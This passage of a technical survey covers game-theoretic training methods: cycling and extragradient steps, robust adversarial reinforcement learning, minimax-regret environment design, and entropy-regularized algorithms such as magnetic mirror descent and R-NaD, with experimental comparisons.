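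Averages can also fail if the payoffs change during training. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) shows that when payoffs vary periodically around a fixed equilibrium, the strategies still recur, but their averages need not approach the equilibrium. For example, if the payoff in the $xy$ game alternates between $xy$ and $-xy$, each switch reverses the players' direction, so they move back and forth along an arc instead of completing a circle. With very small steps and a switch every quarter lap, the average stays at 90% of the players' original distance from the equilibrium.

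It may seem odd that regularized learning cycles, given that entropy regularization leads to the logit QRE. The difference is in what the designer regularizes. In the learning rules above, the player subtracts $h$ once, from totals that keep growing, and the game itself is unchanged. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that the cycling persists whichever regularizer each player uses. Regularizing the payoff applies the penalty at every moment. In the foot-guarding game, the robot's equation becomes

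$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p}=4q-1-\tau\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and the adversary's gains a matching term. The new terms act like friction and make the path spiral inwards, as a similar penalty does in the $xy$ game. The path ends at the QRE and not at the minimax solution.

Extragradient steps remove the cycling in the $xy$ game without changing the payoff. Each player takes a trial step, finds the gradient at the trial point, and uses that gradient to take its real step from its original point. This lets each player react to where its opponent is heading. Each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance shrinks to a twelfth of its initial value in 500 steps. Optimistic steps extrapolate from the last two gradients and do almost as well with only one gradient calculation per step. These results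 rely on the simple shape of $xy$, and neural networks bring other problems that looking ahead does not solve.

### Jumps

Training each player to a best response makes the swings abrupt. If the players in the foot-guarding game take turns doing this, the robot's score after each turn runs 1, 0, 3, 0 metres and then repeats, so the training curve is a sawtooth with no trend. Averaging doesn't help, because the robot guards left half the time instead of a quarter. Reddi and colleagues trace the alternating scheme of Pinto and colleagues to fictitious play, an older method in which each player best responds to the average of its opponent's past play. Those averages converge to an equilibrium in zero-sum matrix games. The alternating scheme trains against a single frozen opponent, so that guarantee doesn't apply.

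A tiny change in payoffs can also cause a large change in the minimax strategy itself. Suppose a robot has two gaits that cover 1 metre and 1.001 metres whatever the adversary does. Its minimax strategy is to always use the second gait, but if that gait's distance falls by 0.002 metres, the minimax strategy becomes to always use the first.

The value of the game cannot jump like this, because it moves by at most $\varepsilon$ if no payoff changes by more than $\varepsilon$. A strategy that was minimax before the change has exploitability of at most $2\varepsilon$ afterwards, so small errors in the modelled payoffs weaken the minimax guarantee only slightly. In the example, a robot that keeps using the second gait loses a millimetre.

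A training run has only noisy estimates of the payoffs, so near a tie the learner's policy can keep changing long after its worst-case payoff has settled. Developers should therefore track exploitability rather than how far the policy moves between checkpoints. This stability in the payoff holds only for zero-sum games. In a coordination game, a small change in the estimated payoffs can also move the players to an equilibrium with very different payoffs.

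### Missing saddle points

The minimax theorem relies on expected payoffs being linear in each player's mixed strategy. It also holds, under standard conditions, when the payoff is concave in the learner's choice and convex in the adversary's. With neural networks, the players choose weights, and the payoff is usually neither concave in the learner's weights nor convex in the adversary's. Max–min and min–max can then differ. If they do, there is no saddle point, which would be a pair of networks that are best responses to each other. For walking robots, max–min equals min–max when each player can use any probability distribution over actions in every state, but control networks usually produce a Gaussian, which has a single peak.

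*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a robot that walks east while an adversary controls a wind from the north or south. We can model this by letting $y$ be the wind, from $-1$ (full south wind) to $1$ (full north wind), and $x$ be how far the robot leans into it, on the same scale. The robot's payoff is $-(x-y)^2$, which is highest when its lean matches the wind.

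The order of play now matters. If the robot commits first, it should stand upright, and its worst case is $-1$. If the adversary commits first, the robot matches the wind and gets 0. Training a robot against a frozen adversary solves the game in which the adversary commits first, which is the wrong order for a robot that has to face unknown winds.

Gradient steps can make this mistake look like success. Suppose the robot starts upright and the wind starts at 0.1. The wind moves away from the robot's lean and the robot follows, until both reach 1 and stop. The training curve rises smoothly to a perfect score of 0, but the robot would score $-4$ against a full south wind. Extragradient steps end in the same place, because the trial step moves both players by the same amount and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

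An adversary that chose north or south with equal probability would fix this. The robot's best lean would be 0 and its payoff $-1$, the same as its worst-case payoff when it commits first. A Gaussian adversary can't play this strategy. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that the robot can counter a narrow Gaussian, while against a wide one it learns that the wind cancels out on average.

They therefore train the learner against several adversaries and draw one at random for each episode. In the wind game, suppose the robot starts at 0 and two adversaries start at 0.1 and 0.2. The robot moves towards their average and overtakes the nearer one, which then does better by blowing the other way. The adversaries end up at $-1$ and $1$, with the robot upright.

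In experiments with simulated robots, Vinitsky and colleagues tested each trained learner against adversaries from other training runs. Learners trained against one adversary scored well against their own adversary but badly against the others. Learners trained against three did well against both their own adversaries and those from other runs. Under physical changes not seen in training, the one-legged hopper's average score rose from 913 with one adversary to 1,598 with three, but the four-legged ant's score barely changed. The hopper's score peaked at about three adversaries. The researchers suspect that adding more lowered the score because the adversaries share a fixed amount of training, but they did not confirm this. They also leave open whether a single adversary with a source of randomness would do as well.

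Another approach, Langevin dynamics, adds random noise to the gradient steps to help the players escape poor solutions. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* tested it by freezing each trained learner and training a new adversary against it. Learners trained with Langevin dynamics scored lower on average than those trained with the method of Pinto and colleagues on all four tasks, although with five runs per task the difference was clear only for balancing a pole on a cart.

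### An adversary that is too strong

Some training runs fail because the adversary can do unlimited damage. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in linear-quadratic systems, a standard test case in control theory where the mathematics is exact. Their main example has a single state $z$, which the learner tries to keep near zero:

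$$z_{t+1}=Az_t+Bu_t+Cw_t.$$

The learner chooses $u=-Kz$ and the adversary chooses $w=-Lz$. The learner minimizes and the adversary maximizes the cost, which at each step is $Qz^2+R_uu^2-R_ww^2$. The last term penalizes the adversary for using force. In the example, $A=2.7$, $B=-0.45$, $C=-0.15$, $Q=R_u=1$ and $R_w\approx2.07$. Without control, the state nearly triples at every step.

When the adversary does nothing, each step multiplies the state by $a=A-BK$, so the learner is stable if $a$ is between $-1$ and $1$. That is not enough to limit an adversary. Suppose $a$ is positive and the adversary pushes with a constant force $w$. The state settles at $Cw/(1-a)$, and the cost per step becomes

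$$w^2\left[\frac{(Q+R_uK^2)\,C^2}{(1-|a|)^2}-R_w\right].$$

If $a$ is negative, the adversary gets the same result by reversing its push at every step. When the bracket is positive, doubling the force quadruples the adversary's gain, so its problem has no finite solution. Putting in the numbers for three learners gives:

| Learner's $K$ | State multiplier $a$ | Damage per unit of squared force | Adversary's problem when force costs 2.07 |
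|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 0.63 | 3.64 | unbounded |
| −5.5 (equilibrium) | 0.23 | 1.17 | finite |
| −6.6 | −0.27 | 1.88 | finite |

For systems with many state variables, Zhang and colleagues give a robust stability condition, which requires that the learner be stable on its own and that any disturbance do less damage than the adversary's penalty for it. The condition guarantees that the adversary's problem has a finite value, and they describe it as almost necessary. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, give an exact condition for whether any controller can keep the cost finite in a closely related game. A disturbance $\delta$ carries a penalty of $\gamma^2\delta^2$ for the adversary and adds $P\delta^2$ to the learner's future costs, where $P$ comes from a standard equation in control theory. A suitable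 controller exists only if that equation has a solution with $P$ below $\gamma^2$, because otherwise the adversary can always gain by making the disturbance larger.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the alternating scheme on their example. Starting from $K=-4.6$, the adversary's updates led directly into the region where the state grows without limit, even when the steps were very small. The learner was stable without an adversary, so ordinary pre-training would not have revealed the problem.

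Starting from $K=-6.6$, the adversary converged to $L=-2.56$, but training the learner against that frozen adversary then destabilized the system. Because the game is zero-sum, the adversary's penalty for using force is subtracted from the learner's cost, and this adversary uses more force when the state is further from zero. As $K$ approaches $-2.92$, the state stops shrinking and each step adds about $-4z^2$ to the learner's cost, so the learner can drive its total cost towards minus infinity by letting the system drift out of control.

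Their remedy is to train the players on two time scales. The learner takes one small step, the adversary trains until it has solved its problem against the new learner, and the process repeats. They proved that this converges to the equilibrium if the starting policy meets the robust stability condition and the learner's steps are small enough. From such a start, simpler schedules with one step each also worked in their simulations, though some with several adversary steps per learner step failed. The starting policy seems to matter at least as much as the schedule, since even one step each converged once they had adjusted the $K=-4.6$ policy to meet the condition.

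No comparable proof covers neural networks, but similar problems occur when training them. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* notes that in systems that are hard to stabilize, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller, and that such an adversary can make the final policy less robust. In the 2026 experiments with Langevin dynamics, an unrestricted adversary kept knocking a simulated walker into positions with a low torso and almost no forward speed, from which the walker could learn little. Penalizing the adversary whenever the walker was close to falling gave higher and steadier learning curves over five runs. Encouraging attacks at those moments made training much less stable.

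### Sparse rewards

A strong adversary does the most harm when rewards are sparse, meaning the learner earns something only if it completes the task. Suppose an adversary designs mazes and the learner gets 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) points out that the adversary's best move is to wall off the goal. Every attempt then earns 0, so the learner has no evidence that one action is better than another. The adversary already has the best score it can get, so training doesn't push it to change either. On a training curve, the learner's score falls to zero early and stays there.

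The task does not have to be impossible. *Adversarial Learning to Reason in an Arbitrary Logic* (2022) describes a game in which an adversary constructs theorems for a learner to prove. The adversary could pick a secret number, run it through a hash function, and ask for a proof that some input gives that output. The theorem is true and the adversary knows the proof, but the learner has almost no chance of finding it because hash functions are easy to compute and very hard to reverse. An adversary that discovered such theorems would have no incentive to try anything else.

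Training on two time scales would make this worse, because a fully trained adversary finds the impossible tasks sooner, and a population of adversaries could all find them. Dennis and colleagues change the adversary's reward instead. They train a second agent on the same mazes and reward the adversary with the difference between that agent's score and the learner's, which estimates the learner's regret. The adversary now gets 0 for an impossible maze, because both agents score 0, and 1 for a maze that only the second agent solves, so it looks for tasks that are difficult but possible.

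In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tested this kind of training on a simulated mouse that has to find cheese in a maze. In randomly drawn mazes, the cheese is nearly always in the same corner, so a mouse trained on them can learn to go to the corner and ignore the cheese. An adversary that seeks high regret moves the cheese, because a mouse that ignores it then misses a reward it could have had. The researchers proved that a policy close to the minimax-regret solution cannot make this mistake. In their experiments, regret-based training led to the mistake less often than training on random mazes, but it still happened in some runs because the training methods did not always reach the minimax-regret solution.

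## Solving the softened game and cooling it towards minimax

A small penalty for moving away from zero is enough to stop the circling in the $xy$ game. Let the learner maximize $xy-\tfrac{\tau}{2}x^2$ and the adversary minimize $xy+\tfrac{\tau}{2}y^2$. The penalties do the same job as entropy bonuses, since both favour moderate choices over extreme ones, and $\tau$ sets their strength. Simultaneous gradient steps of size $\eta$ are now

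$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta\tau)x_t+\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=(1-\eta\tau)y_t-\eta x_t.$$

The cross terms cancel as before, so each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by $(1-\eta\tau)^2+\eta^2$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\tau=0.2$, this factor is 0.9704. After 500 steps the players are about 1,800 times closer to the solution than when they started, whereas without the penalty they were 12 times further away.

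The penalty has to be strong enough for the step size. The factor is below one only if $\eta<2\tau/(1+\tau^2)$. With steps of 0.1, the players drift outwards again if $\tau$ falls below about 0.05. A designer who lowers the temperature during training therefore has to shrink the steps as well.

### Where the damped players end up

In the $xy$ game the penalties pull both players towards zero, which happens to be the solution. Most games lack this symmetry. If the payoff is $(x-1)y$, the solution moves to $x=1$, $y=0$, but the penalties still pull towards zero. Setting both players' gradients to zero gives

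$$x=\frac{1}{1+\tau^2},\qquad y=\frac{\tau}{1+\tau^2}.$$

At $\tau=0.2$ the players settle at 0.96 and 0.19, a distance of 0.196 from the solution. In general, this distance is $\tau/\sqrt{1+\tau^2}$ times the distance between the solution and the point the penalties pull towards.

Entropy has the same effect on mixed strategies. It pulls towards uniform play, which does no harm in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where uniform play is the minimax solution. In the foot-guarding game, it pulls the robot towards guarding left half the time, while the minimax strategy guards left a quarter of the time. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (Zhang and Stella, 2026) describes the resting point as determined jointly by the Nash equilibrium, the reference policy that the penalty pulls towards, and the strength of the pull. A designer can therefore get back to the Nash equilibrium by weakening the pull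 or moving the reference policy.

### Algorithms for a fixed temperature

Cen and colleagues start from an update in which each player flattens its current strategy slightly and then shifts probability towards actions that pay well:

$$\mu_{t+1}(a)\ \propto\ \mu_t(a)^{1-\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta u_a}.$$

The payoffs $u_a$ depend on the opponent's strategy, and ideally each player would compute them against the strategy the opponent is about to adopt. If both players could do this, a step of $\eta=1/\tau$ would take them to the QRE in one iteration, because the flattened term would vanish and leave the logit formula. Neither player knows the other's next strategy, so each iteration uses extragradient, as in the $xy$ game, and first takes a trial step to predict it. The real step then uses each player's payoffs against the opponent's trial strategy.

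In the foot-guarding game at temperature 1, the largest step the theory allows is 1/7. If both players start at 50%, the trial step takes the robot to guarding left 53.6% of the time and the adversary to pushing left 46.4% of the time. The real step takes them to 53.1% and 45.9%. The robot moves less than in its trial because the adversary has already begun pushing left less often. Repeating the process brings them to the QRE at 51% and 26%.

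A second version uses optimistic steps, which reuse payoffs saved from the previous iteration, but the largest step it allows is about half as big.

To measure progress, Cen and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they differ. Let $D_t$ be the divergence between the QRE and the players' strategies after $t$ iterations, added over both players. They prove that

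$$D_t\ \le\ (1-\eta\tau)^t D_0\qquad\text{if}\quad \eta\le\frac{1}{\tau+2\|A\|_\infty},$$

where $\|A\|_\infty$ is the size of the largest payoff. The result covers the strategies that the players are using now, so nobody has to average a long history of networks. If both players start from uniform play, $D_0$ is at most $\log n+\log m$, so very large numbers of actions barely slow the algorithm down. The proof assumes that each player receives its exact expected payoffs, which a training run with sampled episodes can only estimate.

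Magnetic mirror descent, from Sokota and colleagues, is closer to ordinary reinforcement learning because it has no trial step. At each iteration, a player picks the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,q_t(a)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

Here $q_t(a)$ is the current estimate of what action $a$ is worth, $\pi_t$ is the current policy, and $\rho$ is a reference policy called the magnet. With a finite set of actions, the solution is

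$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\ \propto\ \left[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta q_t(a)}\right]^{1/(1+\eta\tau)}.$$

The magnet determines where the policy is drawn, the temperature determines how strongly, and the step size limits how far the policy can move in one iteration. Setting $\pi_{t+1}=\pi_t$ shows what happens once the policy stops changing:

$$\pi(a)\ \propto\ \rho(a)\,e^{q(a)/\tau}.$$

This is the logit formula with the magnet as a prior, and a uniform magnet gives the ordinary QRE. The step size does not appear in the formula, so it affects whether and how fast the players converge, but not which strategies they converge to.

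Sokota and colleagues prove that the update converges for step sizes $\eta$ up to $\tau/L^2$, where $L$ is the size of the largest payoff, and that the divergence shrinks by a factor of at least $1+\eta\tau$ per iteration. In sequential games, the proof requires writing strategies in a form that treats a player's whole plan at once. Reinforcement learning applies the update separately at each decision. For that version, they report convergence to the agent QRE in experiments but have no proof.

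Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, show that the limit on the step size is stricter than it needs to be near the solution. Take matching pennies, where the learner wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they don't. With a uniform magnet, each iteration close to the solution multiplies the squared distance by

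$$\frac{1+\eta^2}{(1+\eta\tau)^2}.$$

With $\eta=1$, the factor is 0.89 at temperature 0.5 and 1.18 at temperature 0.3. In the experiments, the players converged at the higher temperature and oscillated at the lower one. At temperature 0.5, the general proof allows step sizes up to 0.5, while this calculation allows step sizes up to 1.33. However, the newer condition guarantees convergence only from starting points close to the solution.

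### What a lower temperature costs

Lowering the temperature reduces displacement but slows convergence. The table compares the two guarantees for payoffs between −1 and 1, using the largest step each proof allows. Its last column applies the exploitability bound for QRE to a game with 100 actions per player.

| Temperature | Iterations to cut the divergence tenfold, magnetic mirror descent | The same, with trial steps | Bound on the QRE's exploitability |
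|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 230 | 47 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 23,000 | 460 | 0.092 |
| 0.001 | 2.3 million | 4,600 | 0.0092 |

Each tenfold cut in temperature means magnetic mirror descent needs a hundred times as many iterations, because the step size has to shrink along with the pull. With trial steps, it needs only ten times as many. These are worst-case guarantees, and actual runs can be much faster.

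Trial steps make a low fixed temperature practical. At the temperature Cen and colleagues recommend for a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, their algorithm reaches that tolerance in roughly $\|A\|_\infty/\varepsilon$ iterations, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their proof does not require the game to have a unique Nash equilibrium, unlike earlier proofs for the same kind of algorithm without entropy.

The approach also extends to some games with more than two players. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) studies games in which every player's reward is a sum of pairwise contests and all rewards add up to zero. With $N$ players, $H$ time steps and at most $A$ actions each, the number of iterations grows as $N^2H^3\log A/\varepsilon$, again ignoring other logarithms. Every player has to know the rewards and the rules of the environment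 and see the others' policies after each update, but a robot trained from sampled episodes has none of this information.

### Three routes back to Nash

Practitioners who train neural networks usually prefer to start with a stable, high-temperature game and remove the displacement from minimax later. They have three main ways to remove it.

The simplest way to move from the softened game's solution towards minimax is annealing, which lowers the temperature during training, as Reddi and colleagues do in robot control. Another way is to keep the temperature constant and move the magnet towards the current policy. If two players repeatedly solve the damped $(x-1)y$ game and move the magnet to their solution, each round multiplies their distance from the true solution by $\tau/\sqrt{1+\tau^2}$, which is below one at any temperature. At $\tau=0.2$, four rounds reduce a distance of 1 to 0.0015.

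The foot-guarding game behaves similarly. At temperature 0.1 with a uniform magnet, the robot guards left 28.1% of the time and the exploitability is 0.031 metres. Moving both players' magnets to this solution and solving again gives 24.7% and 0.008 metres, and doing so once more gives 24.9% and 0.002 metres. A uniform magnet would need a temperature of about 0.007 to reach the same exploitability.

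Regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD), the method behind the Stratego-playing program DeepNash, puts the penalty into the rewards. As Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, write it, a learner that plays $a$ against an adversary's $b$ receives

$$r(a,b)-\tau\log\frac{\mu(a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(a)}+\tau\log\frac{\nu(b)}{\nu_{\text{ref}}(b)}.$$

The learner loses reward to the adversary when it takes an action that it uses more often than its reference policy $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ does, and gains reward from the adversary when the adversary does the same relative to its own reference, so the game stays zero-sum. From time to time, both references are updated to the current policies. In a game with a single decision, these transfers average out to the same KL penalties as in magnetic mirror descent. In longer games, the transfers are part of the reward, so each player also takes account of those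 it expects later.

Holeček and Lisý point out that magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet and a temperature above zero remains exploitable, whereas R-NaD provably reaches a Nash equilibrium. They know of no convergence result for magnetic mirror descent with a changing magnet or an annealed temperature.

Their remark about fixed magnets has exceptions, since exploitability is zero when the magnet is an equilibrium, as in matching pennies. Their remark about changing magnets is accurate for the algorithm they name, but closely related algorithms have convergence proofs. Zhang and Stella compare their own method with adaptively perturbed mirror descent, which periodically updates its reference strategy and which they describe as convergent in one-shot games.

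Annealing also provably drives the learner's exploitability to zero if the designer holds each temperature long enough. Cen and colleagues mention this as a straightforward extension and omit the details, but the argument is short. The designer holds the temperature at $\tau$ until the two players' possible gains in the softened game add up to less than $\tau$, then halves the temperature and repeats. At the end of each stage, the learner's exploitability is at most $\tau(1+\log n+\log m)$, which goes to zero as $\tau$ does. The argument requires exact payoffs, and it does not cover the schedules people use in practice, which lower the temperature on a timetable regardless of how much the players could still gain.

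| Route | What changes during training | Convergence to a Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Low fixed temperature | Nothing | Proved to within any chosen tolerance |
| Annealing | The temperature falls | Proved if the players nearly solve each stage; no known proof for timetabled schedules of magnetic mirror descent |
| Moving magnet | The reference follows the policy | Proved for some methods that reset it periodically; no known proof for magnetic mirror descent |
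| Reward transformation (R-NaD) | The reference moves in jumps | Proved if the players follow the dynamics exactly |

None of these proofs covers neural networks trained on sampled games.

*Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) reports that weakening the pull of a fixed magnet in Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, at first moved play closer to equilibrium. Once the strength fell below about 0.2, however, the players began to cycle and exploitability rose sharply. Leal concludes that a fixed magnet is not enough. The step size is probably part of the explanation, since a fixed step eventually becomes too large as the temperature shrinks. In Leal's tests on 180 random games, R-NaD with a step size of 1 cycled in about half of them, and it converged in all of them after Leal scaled the step to each game's payoffs.

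### Which equilibrium cooling selects

Some games have many Nash equilibria. In a two-player zero-sum game they all guarantee the learner the same value, but they can prescribe different behaviour. For annealing with a uniform magnet, a short argument identifies the one that the players approach. Let $(\mu_\tau,\nu_\tau)$ be the QRE and $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$ any Nash equilibrium. In the softened game, neither player gains by switching from its QRE strategy to its Nash strategy. Writing this as one inequality per player and combining the two gives

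$$\tau\left[\mathcal{H}(\mu_\tau)+\mathcal{H}(\nu_\tau)\right]\ \ge\ \tau\left[\mathcal{H}(\mu^*)+\mathcal{H}(\nu^*)\right]+\mu^{*\top}A\nu_\tau-\mu_\tau^{\top}A\nu^*.$$

Because of the minimax guarantee, the last two terms sum to at least zero, so at every temperature the QRE has at least as much total entropy as any Nash equilibrium. As the temperature falls to zero, the QRE approaches the Nash equilibrium with the most entropy. With a different magnet, by the same argument, the limit is the Nash equilibrium with the smallest KL divergence from that magnet.

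This proof doesn't cover a moving magnet, and Leal has only experimental evidence for that case. Leal compared R-NaD with CFR+, a version of counterfactual regret minimization, on the 162 random games that both methods solved. R-NaD reached the maximum-entropy equilibrium in all of them, while CFR+ ended at a less random equilibrium in 94%. In Kuhn poker, R-NaD's policy had 99.7% of the maximum entropy. Leal presents the pattern as a conjecture and adds that it depends on starting from a uniform reference, because changing the starting reference changes the result.

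The choice of equilibrium makes no difference to the guarantee against a perfect adversary. Leal found that it changed the payoff against flawed opponents by less than 0.02. The most random equilibrium was the better hedge in Kuhn poker, but no equilibrium was consistently better in the one-shot games.

### Seven thousand training runs

Before this work on regularization, many researchers believed that ordinary policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network in the direction that raises its reward, would not work in games with hidden information. They instead built neural versions of fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). Double oracle keeps a pool of policies, finds an equilibrium among them, and adds a best response to that equilibrium. CFR reduces regret separately at each decision and averages the resulting strategies.

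Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that the older results reflected poor tuning. Magnetic mirror descent raises expected reward, pulls the policy towards randomness, and limits the size of each update. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for training agents, also does all three with an entropy bonus. But magnetic mirror descent works well in these games with more entropy than people normally use for single-agent problems, so earlier tests of PPO may never have included suitable settings.

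Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms on five games: liar's dice with two five-sided dice per player, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and Hex on nine-cell boards with the opponent's moves hidden. In one version, a player who picks an occupied cell tries again, and in the other the player loses the turn. The games have between 6 million and 27 million distinct situations from the players' points of view. The researchers wrote software that computes exact exploitability in each game in under two minutes, so they did not have to rely on toy games or on matches between algorithms, as many earlier comparisons had. Matches may not produce a consistent ranking, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

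For each pairing of algorithm and game, the team tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then reran the best five settings for each pairing with ten new seeds, which added 1,750 runs. Each run lasted 10 million steps, and the whole comparison took more than 345,000 processor-hours.

None of the methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR outperformed the ordinary policy-gradient methods:

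| Method | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, phasic policy gradient, magnetic mirror descent | Regularized policy gradient | Lowest exploitability overall, roughly level with one another |
| R-NaD | Policy gradient with transformed rewards | Matched or came close to them in some cases, usually behind |
| NFSP | Fictitious play | Matched or came close to them in some cases, usually behind |
| PSRO | Double oracle | Mostly uncompetitive, with occasional success in one version of Hex |
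| ESCHER | CFR | Uncompetitive in all five games |

Matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking. R-NaD's result is notable because the method has a proof of convergence to Nash, while PPO with an entropy bonus has none. That proof applies when each stage is solved exactly, and it is evidently a poor guide to which method will do best after 10 million steps with a neural network.

Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge limits to their result. Four of the five games are similar, they tested only one of the dozens of variants of each older approach, and preliminary tests suggested that every algorithm would have kept improving with more training. The team had also predicted the outcome, and it included Sokota, the first author of the paper on magnetic mirror descent. They published all the runs and the tuning procedure so that others could check whether they had treated the rival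 methods fairly.

Holeček and Lisý's experiments suggest that R-NaD's ranking depends on the game. In a 13-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game, R-NaD had an estimated final exploitability of 0.36, against 0.73 for magnetic mirror descent. In Battleship, R-NaD did worse, at 1.16 against 1.02, though the ranges across seeds overlapped. Each figure is the sum of both players' exploitability, measured using trained opponents, so the true values may be higher. Magnetic mirror descent used one set of general-purpose settings throughout.

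### Moving magnets and the value of entropy

A uniform magnet pulls the policy towards every action, including useless ones. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a running average of the policy network's weights. After each update, the magnet moves a small fraction of the way towards the current network, so its pull towards a bad action gradually fades as the policy drops that action.

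They compared this with PPO using two annealing schedules for the entropy bonus, one linear and one following a power law. In the hardest games, a player had to walk across a small grid to reach the square for each move and forfeited if time ran out, so most sequences of steps were worthless. The table gives average exploitability over 24 runs for four of the nine games:

| Game | Linear annealing | Power-law annealing | Moving magnet: current policy | Moving magnet: the magnet itself |
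|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors on a grid | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
| Goofspiel on a grid | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |

In plain biased rock-paper-scissors, the differences were not statistically significant. In the other eight games, either the current policy or the magnet had significantly lower exploitability than both annealed versions.

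The grid version of rock-paper-scissors shows why annealing can fail. Early in training, the strong entropy bonus pushed the policy towards random walking, which usually ends in a forfeit. Once the bonus was weak enough for the policy to stop forfeiting, it was too weak to keep the policy mixing between rock, paper and scissors, so the policy settled near a single move. With the moving magnet, the temperature stayed constant and the policy kept circling near the equilibrium, so the method reduces cycling without eliminating it. This may be why the magnet is often less exploitable than the policy it follows.

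Averaging network weights does not in general average behaviour. The magnet averages successive versions of one network, and the method works probably because these versions are similar enough for their average to behave sensibly. Maidment and colleagues do not prove that it will.

Ota and colleagues tested the effect of removing regularization from their algorithm, KLENT, which uses the magnetic mirror descent update with a uniform magnet. They ran it on five board games: Animal Shogi, Gardner Chess, 9×9 Go, Hex and Othello. Removing the entropy term lowered performance in all five. In Animal Shogi, the win rate rose to 75% and then declined, while the policy's entropy fell almost to zero. Removing the limit on update size also lowered performance, and in 9×9 Go it made the policy change much more abruptly.

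KLENT reached an average win rate of 50% against fixed opponents after 75 million simulator calls. Gumbel AlphaZero, the strongest rival, which searches ahead during training, needed 300 million. After 800 million calls, with all programs allowed to search during matches, KLENT won 77% of its games on average, compared with 54% for Gumbel AlphaZero and 32% for the original AlphaZero.

Both players see the whole board in these games, so a perfect player never needs to randomize. Entropy must therefore help by improving exploration and stability rather than by bringing the policy closer to a mixed equilibrium. These results support softness as an aid to training, but they don't show how well the final policies would hold up against an adversary trained to beat them, because win rates against fixed opponents don't measure exploitability.

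### Convergence without softness

If softness is only there to make training converge, a method that converges without it would make softness unnecessary. Extragradient steps converge without it in the $xy$ game, and similar methods do in many others. But Zhang and Stella note that the convergence proofs for these methods typically assume exact payoffs, and that the methods perform worse with noise.

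Zhang and Stella instead revive the Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory. Let $\bar u$ be a player's average payoff under its current strategy, and write $[z]_+$ for $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The strategy changes according to

$$\frac{d\pi(a)}{dt}=[u_a-\bar u]_+-\pi(a)\sum_{a'}[u_{a'}-\bar u]_+.$$

An action gains probability if it does better than the player's average, and every action loses probability in proportion to how much it has. In the foot-guarding game, a robot facing an even mix of pushes earns 1.5 metres by guarding left and 0.5 by guarding right. If it does each half the time, its average is 1, so it shifts towards guarding left. The process stops only when neither player has an action that beats that player's average, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The formula has no temperature or magnet, so there is no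 displacement to remove.

The proof tracks the quantity

$$\Gamma=\tfrac12\sum_a[u_a-\bar u]_+^2,$$

which measures how much a player could gain by switching. Without noise, $\Gamma$ falls whenever a profitable switch exists, and with suitable step sizes it shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-2/3}$ after $t$ iterations. Because $\Gamma$ is made of squared gains, the largest gain shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$, so making it ten times smaller can take a thousand times as many iterations. The guarantee for a low fixed temperature with trial steps needs only about ten times as many.

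The result assumes a two-player zero-sum game, payoff estimates that are right on average and have limited variance, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. The extension to sequential games also assumes that the probability of reaching each relevant decision stays above some minimum. With noisy payoffs, the players reach only a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, which grows with the noise. Noise causes a systematic error because the formula ignores negative differences. An overestimate can make a useless action look profitable, while an equally large underestimate is cut off at zero. BNN dynamics therefore replace an error that the designer sets through the temperature with one that depends on the quality of the payoff estimates.

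In experiments on variants of rock-paper-scissors and two small poker games, the BNN method usually approached equilibrium faster and more smoothly than adaptively perturbed mirror descent and R-NaD, although the regularized methods sometimes ended with lower exploitability. Its advantage was clearest when the payoffs changed during training. No single combination of temperature and reference schedule worked well for the regularized methods across the different kinds of change. The largest game tested was Leduc poker, and the games that Rudolph and colleagues used have tens of thousands of times as many situations. The convergence proof does not cover the neural-network version of BNN that played Leduc.

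## Choosing which player to soften, and with what

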